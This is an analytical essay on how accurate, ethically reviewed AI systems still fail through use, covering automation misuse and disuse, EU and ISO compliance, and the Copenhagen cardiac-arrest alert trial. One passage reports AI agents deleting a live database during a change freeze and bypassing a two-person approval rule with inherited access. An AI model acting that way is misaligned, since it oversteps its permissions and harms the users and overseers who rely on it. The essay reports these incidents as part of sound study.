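# Human-machine interaction failures in AI systems that comply with ethical guidelines

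## Basic terms and the kinds of failure

A human-machine interaction failure is a bad outcome that arises from the way people and an automated system work together, even though the system performs as its makers said it would. Ethical reviews of artificial intelligence (AI) can miss these failures, because a reviewer can find no problems with a system's accuracy, fairness or handling of personal data and still know little about what tired or hurried people will do with it. Much of the vocabulary comes from human factors research, the study of how people operate machines and make mistakes with them. Researchers in that field encountered the problem in aviation and the military decades before present AI systems existed.

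### A hospital example

In an invented case, a hospital buys a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. In tests on films like the hospital's own, the program found 95 per cent of collapsed lungs and correctly cleared 90 per cent of films without one, as its maker had stated. The hospital's ethics committee checks how the program stores patient data and whether it works equally well for women and men, then approves it on condition that a doctor reads and signs every film. Some months later a manager, pleased with the program's speed, halves the time doctors get for reading X-rays in the evening. By then the doctors know that when the program clears a film, it is almost always right. One night it clears a film that shows a small collapse. The doctor on duty glances at the film, signs it and sends the patient home. Two days later the patient returns, barely able to breathe.

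A system is *technically sound* when it performs within its stated specification on the task it was tested on. A sound system can still make errors, as long as they stay within the stated rate. The program's maker had stated that it would miss one collapsed lung in twenty, and this was one of those misses. A system no longer counts as sound if the task changes to one that nobody has tested, as it would if the hospital began to run the program on children's X-rays.

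A *compliant system* is one that has met the ethical guidelines, or passed the review, that applied to it. The term means little unless the reader knows which review was involved. In this case, the hospital's own committee reviewed the system, and its condition about the doctor's signature still held on paper the night of the mistake.

The program, the evening doctors, the manager and the rota form a *joint system*, which consists of an AI system, the people who use it and the organisation they work in. An *interaction failure* is a bad outcome of the joint system that arises from how people and a technically sound AI system work together. The committee had accuracy figures only for the program, but the patient's safety depended on the whole joint system. Rotner, Hodge and Danley (2020), in *AI Fails*, argue in general for judging an AI system by its effect on people ahead of its accuracy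 or efficiency. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, trace much of the trouble with medical AI to mismatches between a product's design and its users, uses or settings. They expect these mismatches to be harder to predict for AI than for drugs or traditional devices, whose performance depends less on how people interpret them.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

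The standard names for what can go wrong between people and automation come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). The paper defines *use* as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, in which people rely on automation where they should not, and so fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. *Disuse* is ignoring or abandoning automation that would have helped. Neither misuse nor disuse implies bad intent.

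The invented program could provoke both. Suppose the hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a month and 40 show a collapsed lung. The program finds 38 of the 40 and misses 2. Of the other 960 films, it clears 864 and raises a false alarm on 96. Its clear results are correct in 864 of 866 cases, or 99.8 per cent, so a doctor who checks them will be tempted to stop. Only 38 of its 134 alarms are genuine, about 28 per cent, so doctors may come to ignore them. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because whoever set the balance between false alarms and missed cases did not account for the base rate, which is how common the condition is.

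*Abuse*, the least intuitive of the four terms, means that designers automate functions, and managers introduce the automation, without due regard for the consequences for human performance. It does not imply cruelty or sabotage. The operator is left with whatever tasks the machine does not do. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. What looks like user error in an accident may therefore begin with managers or designers. The hospital doctor misused the program, but the manager had first removed the time needed to use it properly. Designers can also contribute to such errors, though less directly. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), a commentary on the work of Lisanne Bainbridge, applies the term "design-induced error" to operating problems that start with the people who built the equipment.

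A fatal train crash shows this happening in a real organisation, although the automation there was train control, not AI. On 6 January 1996 a Washington Metrorail train under automatic control slid past the platform at Shady Grove, Maryland, and hit a parked, empty train, killing the operator. In its *Safety Recommendation* to the transit authority, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported no defect in the train's brakes and focused on what managers had done. Seven weeks earlier the authority had ended routine manual driving in all weathers, through an instruction that was first given orally and bypassed its own procedure for changing rules. That night the train had already overrun the previous station, so it failed to pick up its usual speed setting of 59 mph and defaulted to a limit of 75. The train's anti-slide unit met its specification, which required a deceleration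 of only 0.88 mph per second on slippery rails, but the signalling layout assumed at least 1.65. Controllers in the operations centre did not see the accident coming, and the board concluded that they would have lacked the authority to act even if they had, because certain decisions needed approval from executives.

This was a clear case of abuse, because the authority made automatic driving compulsory before it understood the limits of the equipment and left the staff without the means to correct for them. But it was not a pure interaction failure, because the mismatch between the brakes and the signalling was a design fault, and managers who bypass their own safety rules cannot claim compliance.

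Official definitions can leave out this upper layer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defined "use error" in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) as a user's action or omission that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result the user did not expect. The result must also cause harm or be capable of causing it, and device failure alone must not account for it. The "user" is whoever operates or handles the device. Under that definition, the hospital doctor committed a use error, but the manager, who never touched the program, could not have. The FDA revised the guidance in August 2026, and Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, reports that the definitions were updated but the central framework did not change.

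Different authors also use the four words differently. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) uses them to describe whether the user intends to use the output as the designer meant it to be used. In *AI Governance in Higher Education*, Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025) use misuse to mean applying a tool in a context for which nobody validated it, and they treat overtrust separately. The 1997 meanings are more useful here because they describe what people do with automation without specifying their motives.

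### Model errors, malicious use and systems unfit from the start

Many AI failures are not interaction failures and need different remedies. In a *model error*, the system itself gets the task wrong in a way that its specification does not allow for. Weuts and colleagues describe a model of pneumonia patients that associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, but it arose because doctors had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. Using the model's estimates to decide who needed care would have endangered those patients, and the remedy is to fix the model.

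In *malicious use*, someone intends the bad outcome. The system may work perfectly, and the person may know exactly what they are doing. Rotner and colleagues mention reports that people can target individual voters with falsified information to sway their choice. The FDA's 2016 guidance on medical devices similarly separated use error from "abnormal use", which covers intentional acts that break the rules, are reckless or amount to sabotage, and that no reasonable design of the controls could prevent.

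Other systems are *unfit from the start*, either because they are unlawful or because they are so badly built that careful use cannot fix them. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that had learned, from records of a mostly male workforce, to penalise female candidates. Weuts and colleagues treat this as a data failure. Recruiters who followed the tool would have discriminated, and a review that forbade discrimination should have stopped the tool before anyone used it.

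Two questions can help sort a doubtful case. Did the system stay within its specification, and would using it as the reviewers had assumed have prevented the outcome? For the hospital, the answer to both is yes. A vigilant doctor might also have caught the pneumonia model's mistake, but the doctor would then have been correcting a defect that nobody had declared.

Many real incidents involve both a model error and a failure in how people and the system work together. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 documented incidents with AI agents, systems that take actions for a user with some independence. It defines an interaction failure as any breakdown between a person and an agent that has negative consequences for the people who use or encounter the agent. This is broader than the definition above because it does not require the agent to be technically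 sound. One of its examples is a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a founder's live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. The agent disobeyed, which is a model error, but it was able to delete live data because of how people had set it up. In the same year, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while working on a bug, bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for roughly thirteen hours. The paper concludes that what a person can see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends on how the agent is deployed as well as on the underlying model. Under the narrower definition, users and organisations can still be at fault when the model is too. The definition separates the two faults so that a better model is not mistaken for a remedy to both.

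Model error and weak checking also occur together in ordinary conversations with chatbots. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined 100,000 exchanges and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79 per cent of the AI's failures. This silence is weak evidence that users believed the answers, because a user may notice a bad answer and leave. When they substituted answers from three newer models, failures became much rarer, but the great majority of those that remained were still invisible in the same sense.

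### Harm and forgone benefit

The hospital patient was harmed. Suppose instead that the doctors, tired of 96 false alarms a month, had muted the program and gone back to reading films without it. No patient would be worse off than before the program arrived. But the hospital approved it to catch collapsed lungs that doctors overlook, and those patients would still go home undiagnosed.

*Harm* means people end up worse off than they would have been without the system. *Forgone benefit* means they end up no worse off than without it, but worse off than if people had used it as the approval assumed. In an invented example, doctors who read alone, with enough time, miss 1 of the month's 40 collapsed lungs. The program and the doctors make mistakes independently, and a doctor who has overlooked a collapse always finds it once the program raises an alarm.

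| How the hospital works | Collapsed lungs missed per month |
|---|---|
| Doctors read alone, before the program | 1 |
| Doctors read every film with care and answer every alarm, as approved | 0.05, or one in 20 months |
| Doctors accept every clear result | 2 |
| Doctors ignore the program | 1 |

If doctors accept every clear result from the program, they miss twice as many cases as before, which is harm. If they ignore the program, they miss as many as before and lose all of the expected gain. In practice, the real gain would be smaller than expected because doctors and programs tend to overlook the same faint signs. The program is equally accurate in every row that includes it.

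Overreliance corresponds only loosely to harm, and underreliance to lost benefit. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke associate underreliance with errors of omission and overreliance with errors of commission, and they note that both can hurt patients. Overreliance can also lead to an omission, as it did with the hospital doctor. The FDA's 2016 guidance counted compromised medical care as harm, and a regulator could well call care compromised when staff ignore a working alarm.

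Forgone benefit rarely makes the news, so records of AI failures tend to undercount it. Wang and colleagues drew their incidents from two public repositories of cases in which AI caused harm or stirred controversy, then discarded 52 candidates in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. A muted program would seldom get into such a collection. Detecting the lost benefit requires comparing results with and without the system, as a clinical trial does. Several of the best-documented failures of accurate systems are cases of forgone benefit found through such comparisons.

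### Three causes and how they connect

Three causes account for most of what follows in the hospital. The first is *user mismanagement*, the poor handling of a system by its users or by the organisation that deploys it, regardless of who is to blame. The manager's cut in reading time is an example, as would be a badly worded instruction to the program or a decision to leave it switched off. The second is weak critical evaluation, when people accept an output without checking it against what they can see for themselves. Its best-known form is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. The third is the slower effect of automation on the work itself, which changes what people practise and what they can still do unaided.

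In the hospital, each of these makes the others worse. With half the reading time, doctors check less carefully and accept more clear results on trust. Junior doctors who train on those evenings seldom read a film from scratch. After a year or two they may lack the skill to overrule the program, and restoring the reading time would not bring it back. The manager sees that doctors rarely disagree with a clear result, takes this as proof that the program needs little supervision, and cuts the hours again.

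Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, describe a similar cascade across several fields. Poorly defined roles, or jobs reduced to passive monitoring, make people complacent and less aware of the situation, and long reliance then erodes their abilities. The model synthesizes earlier literature and is offered for future testing, so it is better evidence that the sequence is plausible than that it is common. The NTSB's Metrorail investigation documents one step in this sequence. It found that ending routine manual driving left operators no opportunity to maintain their proficiency, and it raised concern about their ability to take over when automatic control was unavailable. But the ban on routine manual driving had been in place for only seven weeks when the train crashed, too short a time for lost skill to explain much of what happened that night.

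## What compliance with ethical guidelines establishes

The invented hospital's committee looked at data storage and equal performance for women and men, and attached one condition about signatures. Real committees can work from many published guidelines. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88 per cent of them issued after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73 and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all 84, and documents that shared a principle differed on what it meant and how to apply it. Avoiding harm appeared in 60 and doing good in 41. More than half of the 84 documents therefore had no explicit principle of benefit that a reviewer could cite against a system whose only problem is that nobody uses it.

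To say that a system "follows ethical guidelines" conveys little until one knows which guidelines, and what its owners had to show.

### The EU guidelines and the self-assessment list

An independent expert group appointed by the European Commission published the best-known European text, its guidelines for "trustworthy AI", on 8 April 2019. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* how 52 experts wrote the guidelines and received more than 500 comments on a first draft. The guidelines are voluntary, and the group wanted practical guidance so that adherence would not become an "empty PR-exercise".

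The guidelines from the High-Level Expert Group on AI begin with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can find out what a system does and why. The group derived seven requirements from these principles, and the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises them. In July 2020 the group published a checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), with questions under each requirement. The table gives examples of these questions and the kind of evidence that would support a "yes".

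| Requirement | Examples of the questions | Evidence that would support a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Are there procedures to stop end-users relying too much on the system? Have its overseers had specific training? | A written procedure, training records |
| Technical robustness and safety | Does the organisation monitor and document accuracy? Does it have tested fallback plans? | Test results, the plans |
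| Privacy and data governance | Did the organisation carry out a data protection impact assessment? | The assessment |
| Transparency | Can the organisation trace which data and which model led to a decision? | Logs |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Did the organisation measure the system against its chosen definition of fairness? | Error rates for each group |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Could the system deskill the workforce, and what has the organisation done about it? | Consultation records, a training plan |
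| Accountability | Can independent third parties audit the system? | An audit trail |

In a disclaimer to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), members of the Commission's expert group offer no guarantee that a system assessed with the list complies with the seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The group advises organisations to complete the list with a mixed team, which may include the staff who will work with the system, and lets them pick the elements that suit their sector and add others. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot of an earlier version.

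The list covers interaction failure better than its critics sometimes admit. It has separate questions on overreliance, training for overseers, deskilling and users' understanding. But many of them cover only whether the organisation has considered a risk or put a measure in place, and the invented hospital could truthfully give good answers to those. For example, it could say it had a procedure against overreliance, because a doctor had to read and sign every film.

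A few questions go further. The group asks whether organisations continuously survey users about their understanding of the system's decisions, and whether they have a well-defined process to monitor if the system is meeting its goals. It warns in a footnote that performance metrics are only an abstraction of how a system behaves. An organisation that took these questions seriously would collect evidence about results in use, but the list sets no threshold for how good those results must be. The organisation could also answer "yes" to the question about monitoring before it had any results.

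### Standards for management and impact assessment

Organisations that want something more formal than a self-assessment now turn to international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. Published in 2023, it sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation must assess risks and the effects of its systems on people and society, run internal audits and have senior managers review the results. An outside body can then certify the organisation. Auditors rely largely on records, which they sample and discuss with staff. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not the results of any particular system.

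Its companion, ISO/IEC 42005, appeared in 2025 and gives guidance on the impact assessments themselves. An organisation following it records a system's purpose, whom the system may affect, its foreseeable benefits and harms, and how people might misuse it. This guidance is more relevant to the hospital's problem, because a good assessor could have predicted that doctors would stop checking clear results. But that would only have been a prediction, and the assessor would also have needed to guess that a manager would later halve the reading time.

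### Three senses of compliance

"Compliant" can describe three different achievements, and much of the disagreement about whether ethical systems can do harm comes from sliding between them.

*Documentary compliance* means that the required documents and procedures exist. The hospital had a signed approval and a written rule.

*Property compliance* means the system has the features the guidelines call for, such as adequate accuracy, similar error rates across groups, secure data and a way for a person to intervene. Establishing it requires testing the system as well as reviewing documentation. The X-ray program had these features when it missed the collapsed lung.

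*Outcome compliance* means that what happens to people when the system is used is acceptable under the guidelines' own principles, including prevention of harm. The hospital failed to meet this standard once its doctors were missing more collapsed lungs with the program than they had without it.

Documentary compliance is the easiest of the three kinds to obtain and the weakest evidence of the other two. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* cites a study by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran of large American firms, the Fortune 1000 as listed in 1994. Most of the firms had adopted cheap measures such as ethics codes, but they varied widely in how far they acted on them. Ruster finds the same pattern in AI, citing Bughin's 2024 study of large global firms, few of which had implemented responsible AI thoroughly. Both studies cover companies' general programmes rather than individual systems, so we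 cannot infer from them how often a particular system complies only on paper, but they do give a reason to ask for more evidence than the policy.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for saying that a compliant system can still do harm runs as follows.

1. Reviews mostly establish documentary and property compliance.
2. Outcomes depend on the joint system, which includes the users and their organisation.
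3. The behaviour of the joint system does not follow from the properties of the AI system.
4. So a system can pass its review and still do harm, or fail to deliver the benefit that justified it.

The first premise generalises about reviews and is the easiest to dispute. It fits the EU list and the management standard, as their questions and records show. It fits less well where a regulator requires a clinical trial in which real staff use the product, since such a trial measures outcomes directly. Timing still supports the premise, because a committee deciding whether to introduce a system cannot yet inspect the results of introducing it, and even a good trial measures outcomes only for the staff and working conditions it included.

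The second premise needs little defence for any system that advises people. For example, a program that just marks X-rays can affect a patient only through what somebody does with the mark.

Arithmetic is enough to establish the third premise. Each month the invented program clears two films that do show a collapsed lung. Let *q* be the share of cleared films that doctors read with full care, and suppose that they choose which films to skim without regard to what is on them. A careful doctor misses one collapse in forty and a doctor who skims misses them all. If doctors also answer every alarm, the expected number of missed cases per month is

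2(1 − *q*) + 2*q*/40 = 2 − 1.95*q*.

Doctors working without the program missed 1, so the program does harm once *q* falls below about 0.51, when doctors skim nearly half of the films it clears. The program's accuracy is the same at every value of *q*, and so is the paperwork, because doctors also sign the films they skim. No amount of further testing on the program alone would measure *q*.

The signature shows that the argument's third premise needs a small correction. It covers only the AI system's properties, so a defender could reply that the documents provide the missing assurance by telling staff how to behave. But a written rule determines what people do only if they follow it, and Ruster's material on ethics codes gives reason not to assume they will. The premise should say that the joint system's behaviour follows neither from the AI system's properties nor from the procedures on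 file.

For *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) asked people who design and manage machine-learning models in finance to draw the main steps of their work. The resulting map covers experiments with a model, deployment and monitoring, and consists almost entirely of technical components. It largely omits the people who act on a model's predictions, the rules by which they decide and the institutions around them. Drawing on earlier research, Dobbe and Wolters then identified eight dimensions of the wider system in which vulnerabilities emerge, and checked these in interviews about two real applications. The study covered one industry, relied on a single outside company for its map of current practice, and took place before the spread of generative AI. It is good evidence of where organisations direct their attention, but it provides no evidence of how often harm results.

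One could respond to the third premise by testing the joint system itself, with real doctors in a realistic setting. This narrows the gap considerably but cannot close it, because the joint system may be different a year later, after staff have grown used to the program and managers have changed the rota.

The conclusion is only that harm can occur even when an AI system complies with ethical guidelines. A single sound example would prove this, but would not show whether it is common.

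### Was the system ever compliant?

A defender of the guidelines can reject the conclusion by denying that the hospital's program was compliant. Human agency and oversight is the first of the seven requirements, and the expert group explicitly mentions overreliance. Smuha explains that the group applied its standard of trustworthiness to the actors and processes involved in an AI system, including its use, and wanted robustness in a social as well as a technical sense. On this reading, the guidelines already cover the joint system. A hospital whose doctors sign without looking has failed the oversight requirement, regardless of what its files contain, so it is not a counterexample. ISO/IEC 42001 offers similar support, since one of its controls calls on organisations to keep a system to its intended uses.

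Whether this objection works depends on what compliance means. It fails if compliance is meant in the documentary sense, because the procedure existed and the committee had approved it.

It doesn't work in the property sense either, because the assessment list from the High-Level Expert Group on AI defines a human in the loop as the *capability* for human intervention in every decision cycle. The evening doctor had that capability with every film and could have taken a second look without any change to the program. A system can therefore have oversight as a feature even if the person seldom exercises it.

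The objection succeeds in the outcome sense of compliance, which requires acceptable results in use, because a system whose users fail badly enough does not comply. But nobody could then certify a system before its introduction, since the relevant facts would not yet exist. The hospital's approval would show only that the committee hoped the program would comply. The claim that compliant systems do no harm through use would also be true by definition, so it would not help a hospital decide what to buy.

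In a more plausible version, oversight is a continuing duty, so the hospital complied when it approved the program and lapsed when the manager halved the reading time. That seems right for this hospital, because the cut made it hard for doctors to meet the committee's condition. But accepting this version means conceding most of what the argument was meant to establish, because the approval stayed on file unchanged and nothing in the review would have revealed the lapse.

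The continuing-duty version is less effective against a slower decline. Suppose the manager never changes the rota, and the doctors are trained, have enough time and look at every film. After months of clear results that are right 99.8 per cent of the time, they look a little less carefully each week. The hospital never breaks a rule that an inspector could check, yet *q* gradually falls and may eventually pass the point at which patients would be better off without the program. A stricter guideline could require the hospital to measure *q* or the missed cases themselves. That would be an improvement, and it would amount to requiring evidence of outcomes.

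Here, "compliant" means compliant in the documentary and property senses, as judged by a named review at a stated time. A reader who prefers the outcome sense can treat every case that follows as one where the review wrongly suggested compliance, and the practical problem will be the same. The EU has since adopted legal duties of human oversight for high-risk systems, which raise the same question about what counts as fulfilling them.

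The guidelines are also limited at the point of use because they address "AI practitioners". Smuha notes that this definition leaves out anyone who uses a system as an end-user or consumer. The hospital and the program's maker are practitioners, but the doctor reading films at night is an end-user. The guidelines reach the doctor only through the training, time and instructions the hospital chooses to provide.

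### Limits in the guidelines, and in the purpose

People who have tried to apply the EU guidelines also report difficulties. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) applies the guidelines to a program that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Dispatchers there had been missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital, losing the chance each time to talk the caller through resuscitation. The program had been in use since autumn 2020.

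Zicari and colleagues list five limits of the guidelines. The guidelines are not adapted to any particular field, so words such as "fairness" and "well-being" have no fixed meaning in an emergency call centre. They offer mainly a static checklist that does not account for changes in the AI over time. They do not separate what applies during design from what applies after a system is in service. There are no established best practices for carrying them out. Finally, although trustworthy AI is supposed to be lawful, the guidelines do not explicitly cover how to assess whether it is.

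The charge that the checklist is static conflicts with the European Commission's description of it as "dynamic", and each side has a point. The list includes questions about continual learning, changes that should trigger a new safety review, and continuous monitoring of the system's adherence to the list itself. An organisation could return to it every month, but nothing in the list requires this, and a "yes" recorded at launch stays in the file. Zicari and colleagues worry chiefly about change in the AI, but the complaint also applies to interaction failures that occur when the AI stays the same. In the invented example, the doctors' habits and the rota changed while the program did not, so a reviewer who returned only for new software versions would have had no reason to come back.

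General ethical guidelines also lack attention to context. Whether a dispatcher should follow an alert depends on how long the call has lasted, what the caller is saying and what else the dispatcher must do at that moment. A general list can prompt an organisation to think about overreliance, but it cannot specify what overreliance would look like in a particular call centre. Zicari and colleagues responded with their own longer procedure, Z-Inspection, in which specialists from several fields work through scenarios of use.

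Shen argues in *Not the machine's fault* that many AI failures lie in the purpose for which people use computation. If so, asking whether the machine or its users malfunctioned may miss the main decision, which is the choice of purpose. An employer could buy an accurate program that estimates which staff are likely to resign, train managers to read its output correctly, and have them use it as intended, to deny those staff promotion.

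The expert group's guidance partly allows for this, because its idea of a "human in command" includes the power to decide not to use an AI system in a given situation. But most of the questions in the list assume that the system's purpose is settled, and an organisation can answer nearly all of them without asking whether that purpose is good. Shen's point also limits the argument about interaction failures. If a harm would have occurred even with perfectly careful use, it would be wrong to blame careless users for it or to try to prevent it with training. Someone would have to withdraw the system or give it another task.

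### A test for genuine cases

A case supports the claim that compliant systems can fail through use only if it satisfies three conditions.

- **Performance to specification.** The system performed within its stated limits, on the task and the kind of people for which its makers tested it. A general reputation for accuracy is not enough.
- **A documented review.** The system met a named guideline or passed a named review, at a known date and with known conditions. A company's statement that it takes ethics seriously does not count.
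- **Harm or lost benefit through use.** Using the system as the reviewers expected would have prevented the harm or delivered the benefit.

The third condition usually requires a comparison. For the hospital, this would mean comparing the number of collapsed lungs missed before and after the program was introduced, and in a period when doctors demonstrably read every film. Without such a comparison, an observer may mistake one of the program's permitted errors, which careful doctors might also have missed, for a failure of use.

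The most famous scandals about automated decisions fail the test. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which fits Shen's description well, calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year. This produced false debts for people whose earnings rose and fell. On a generous reading, the scheme performed to specification, since the calculation ran as designed. But the design used an average to estimate what people had earned in particular fortnights, and in 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt raised this way was not valid. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method might not be consistent with the legislation. Officials could not have made the debts lawful by using the system better.

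The Dutch tax administration scored applications for childcare benefit with a risk model that considered whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory. Officials also treated families harshly, and their conduct is worth studying to understand how organisations use systems that flag people as suspicious. But a system that discriminates unlawfully does not satisfy any competent review, and the first step in fixing this one is to remove nationality from the model. Amazon's recruitment tool, described earlier, fails for a similar reason.

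Real failures often have mixed causes, so these strict exclusions will leave out cases in which users made a bad system worse. Such cases can still teach something about how people respond to automation, but they cannot show that an ethics review gave false assurance, because either there was no adequate review or an adequate one would have rejected the system.

The second condition can also exclude promising cases. Zicari and colleagues were still assessing the Copenhagen program when they published, and they aimed to find problems and make recommendations, so their work is not an approval. Citing the program as a compliant system would require a different approval.

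## Systems that users ignore or stop using

In a well-documented case, dispatchers in Copenhagen apparently disregarded an accurate program that alerted them to possible cardiac arrests. Researchers tested the program in 2018 and 2019, so the results are better evidence about how people respond to alerts than about what speech software can do now. The trial's own figures make the dispatchers' behaviour look more reasonable than a plain case of disuse.

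### The Copenhagen alert

The region's emergency medical service, Den Præhospitale Virksomhed, explained the idea in a set of slides, *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017). The region had about 1,300 cardiac arrests outside hospital each year, and in around 250 of them nobody recognised the arrest until the ambulance arrived. The chance of survival falls by roughly 10 per cent with every minute without chest compressions. The service had just reviewed 1,300 recorded calls to find out why staff missed some arrests. In 2016 it began working with Corti, a new company whose software could find patterns in speech.

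The World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018), part of the early publicity, reported that the system detected 95 per cent of cardiac arrests, compared with about 73 per cent for dispatchers. The research team's own test on recorded calls from 2014 found a lower rate for the software, 84.1 per cent.

The software transcribes the conversation and calculates, second by second, the probability that the patient's heart has stopped. If the probability passes a set threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen. Zicari and colleagues report that the developers made the software ignore background noise because passing buses and scraping chairs sounded like the gasping breaths of a patient in cardiac arrest and set off false alerts.

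*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial, which ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Each time the software flagged a call, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The researchers then checked the flagged calls against the national cardiac arrest registry and analysed the 654 that were confirmed arrests and met their other criteria. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1 per cent) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 per cent) when they did not. The P value was 0.15, which means a gap at least this large would appear about 15 per cent of the time if the alerts made no difference.

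The alert did not make dispatchers faster either. Dispatchers in both groups took 1.7 minutes on average to recognise a cardiac arrest, and they gave instructions for chest compressions about equally often. Those who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, and those from whom it was hidden did so 22 seconds after it would have appeared. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, although the software had detected 85.0 per cent of arrests across all the calls it processed and dispatchers had detected 77.5 per cent.

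### How often an alert was right

Those last two percentages measure *sensitivity*, the share of real cases that a test or a person detects. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that they correctly rule out. A dispatcher cannot work out from these two measures alone how likely an alert is to be right. That likelihood, the *positive predictive value*, also depends on the base rate, which is why only about 28 per cent of the hypothetical X-ray program's alarms were genuine.

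The software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a cardiac arrest. Its specificity was 97.4 per cent, so it wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of the other 167,939 calls.

- True alerts: 1,110 × 0.850 ≈ 944
- False alerts: 167,939 × 0.026 ≈ 4,370
- Share of alerts that were right: 944 ÷ (944 + 4,370) ≈ 18 per cent

More than four in five alerts were false. When dispatchers suspected a cardiac arrest on their own, they were right 55.8 per cent of the time.

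A more sensitive program would barely have raised the share of correct alerts. Even if the software had detected every arrest, only about 20 per cent of its alerts would have been right. Raising specificity to 99.4 per cent at the same sensitivity would have made half of them right. But raising specificity usually lowers sensitivity, and the Copenhagen team had deliberately favoured sensitivity because it considered a missed arrest much worse than a false alert. That choice is defensible, but it meant that most of the alerts dispatchers saw were false.

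The service's roughly 65 dispatchers each saw an average of about 40 alerts during the 16-month trial, and about 33 of these were false. Most of the correct ones concerned arrests that the dispatcher would have recognised anyway. If dispatchers had missed arrests at the same rate as in the group without alerts, only about 30 of the displayed alerts, fewer than one for every two dispatchers, would have pointed to an arrest that the dispatcher was going to miss. Zicari and colleagues also found no structured way for ambulance crews to tell dispatchers what they had seen at the scene, so a dispatcher who dismissed a correct alert might never have learned of the mistake.

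### Whether it was unreasonable to ignore the alerts

Even the figure of 18 per cent overstates how useful the alerts were, because it includes arrests that dispatchers recognised without help. An alert can change the outcome only when the dispatcher does not already suspect an arrest. In the group without visible alerts, dispatchers missed 32 arrests that the software had flagged, and the software raised 2,161 false alerts. So when a dispatcher finished a flagged call without suspecting an arrest, the chance that the software was right was about 1 in 70. The true chance is somewhat higher, because dispatchers also wrongly suspected an arrest in some of those 2,161 calls, but it cannot be much higher than 1 in 50.

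The case for responding to a 1 in 70 chance depends on what the response requires, and published accounts differ on what dispatchers had to do. According to Blomberg and colleagues, a dispatcher who heeded an alert was to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) report in *To explain or not to explain?* that, under the protocol, dispatchers were to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, and could then disregard the alert.

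Asking two questions takes a few seconds, so a dispatcher should nearly always do it for a 1 in 70 chance that someone's heart has stopped. The same chance does not so clearly justify sending a doctor. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers had always followed the alerts, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and made 1,519 more urgent ambulance dispatches, or about 28 for each extra arrest. This would have raised the total number of urgent dispatches by 2.7 per cent. Fewer than 10 per cent of patients generally survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital, so the 54 recognitions would have saved far fewer than 54 lives, and some of the extra ambulances would have been unavailable to other patients. An emergency service might still decide that the gain justifies the extra dispatches, but it should not leave that decision to one dispatcher in the middle of a call.

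It was reasonable for dispatchers not to send a doctor based on the alert alone if they had first asked the two questions again, but unreasonable to skip the questions. Blomberg and colleagues do not report how often dispatchers asked again, so the trial does not show which was typical.

Amann and colleagues suggest that patients might do better if dispatchers had no part in the decision. The figures do not support this, because the software missed 15 per cent of arrests, and in the earlier test on recorded calls dispatchers recognised some that it had missed. Without dispatchers' judgement, a service would miss such arrests and send a full response to every false alert.

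### What the trial could have detected

The design of the trial left little room for a benefit to appear. It compared only calls that the software had flagged, and these were easier than average for dispatchers to recognise too. Dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent of all cardiac arrests, but 90.5 per cent of the flagged ones even when they saw no alert. Following every alert could therefore have added at most 9.5 percentage points, but Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial around a difference of 10 points. They also finished with 654 calls when their plan required 712.

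The observed difference was 2.6 points. By a rough calculation, the data are reasonably compatible with a true difference anywhere from 2 points worse to 7 points better (the 95 per cent confidence interval). The alerts may have done nothing, or they may have closed most of the available gap. "No significant improvement" correctly describes this result, but it does not establish that dispatchers ignored the alerts.

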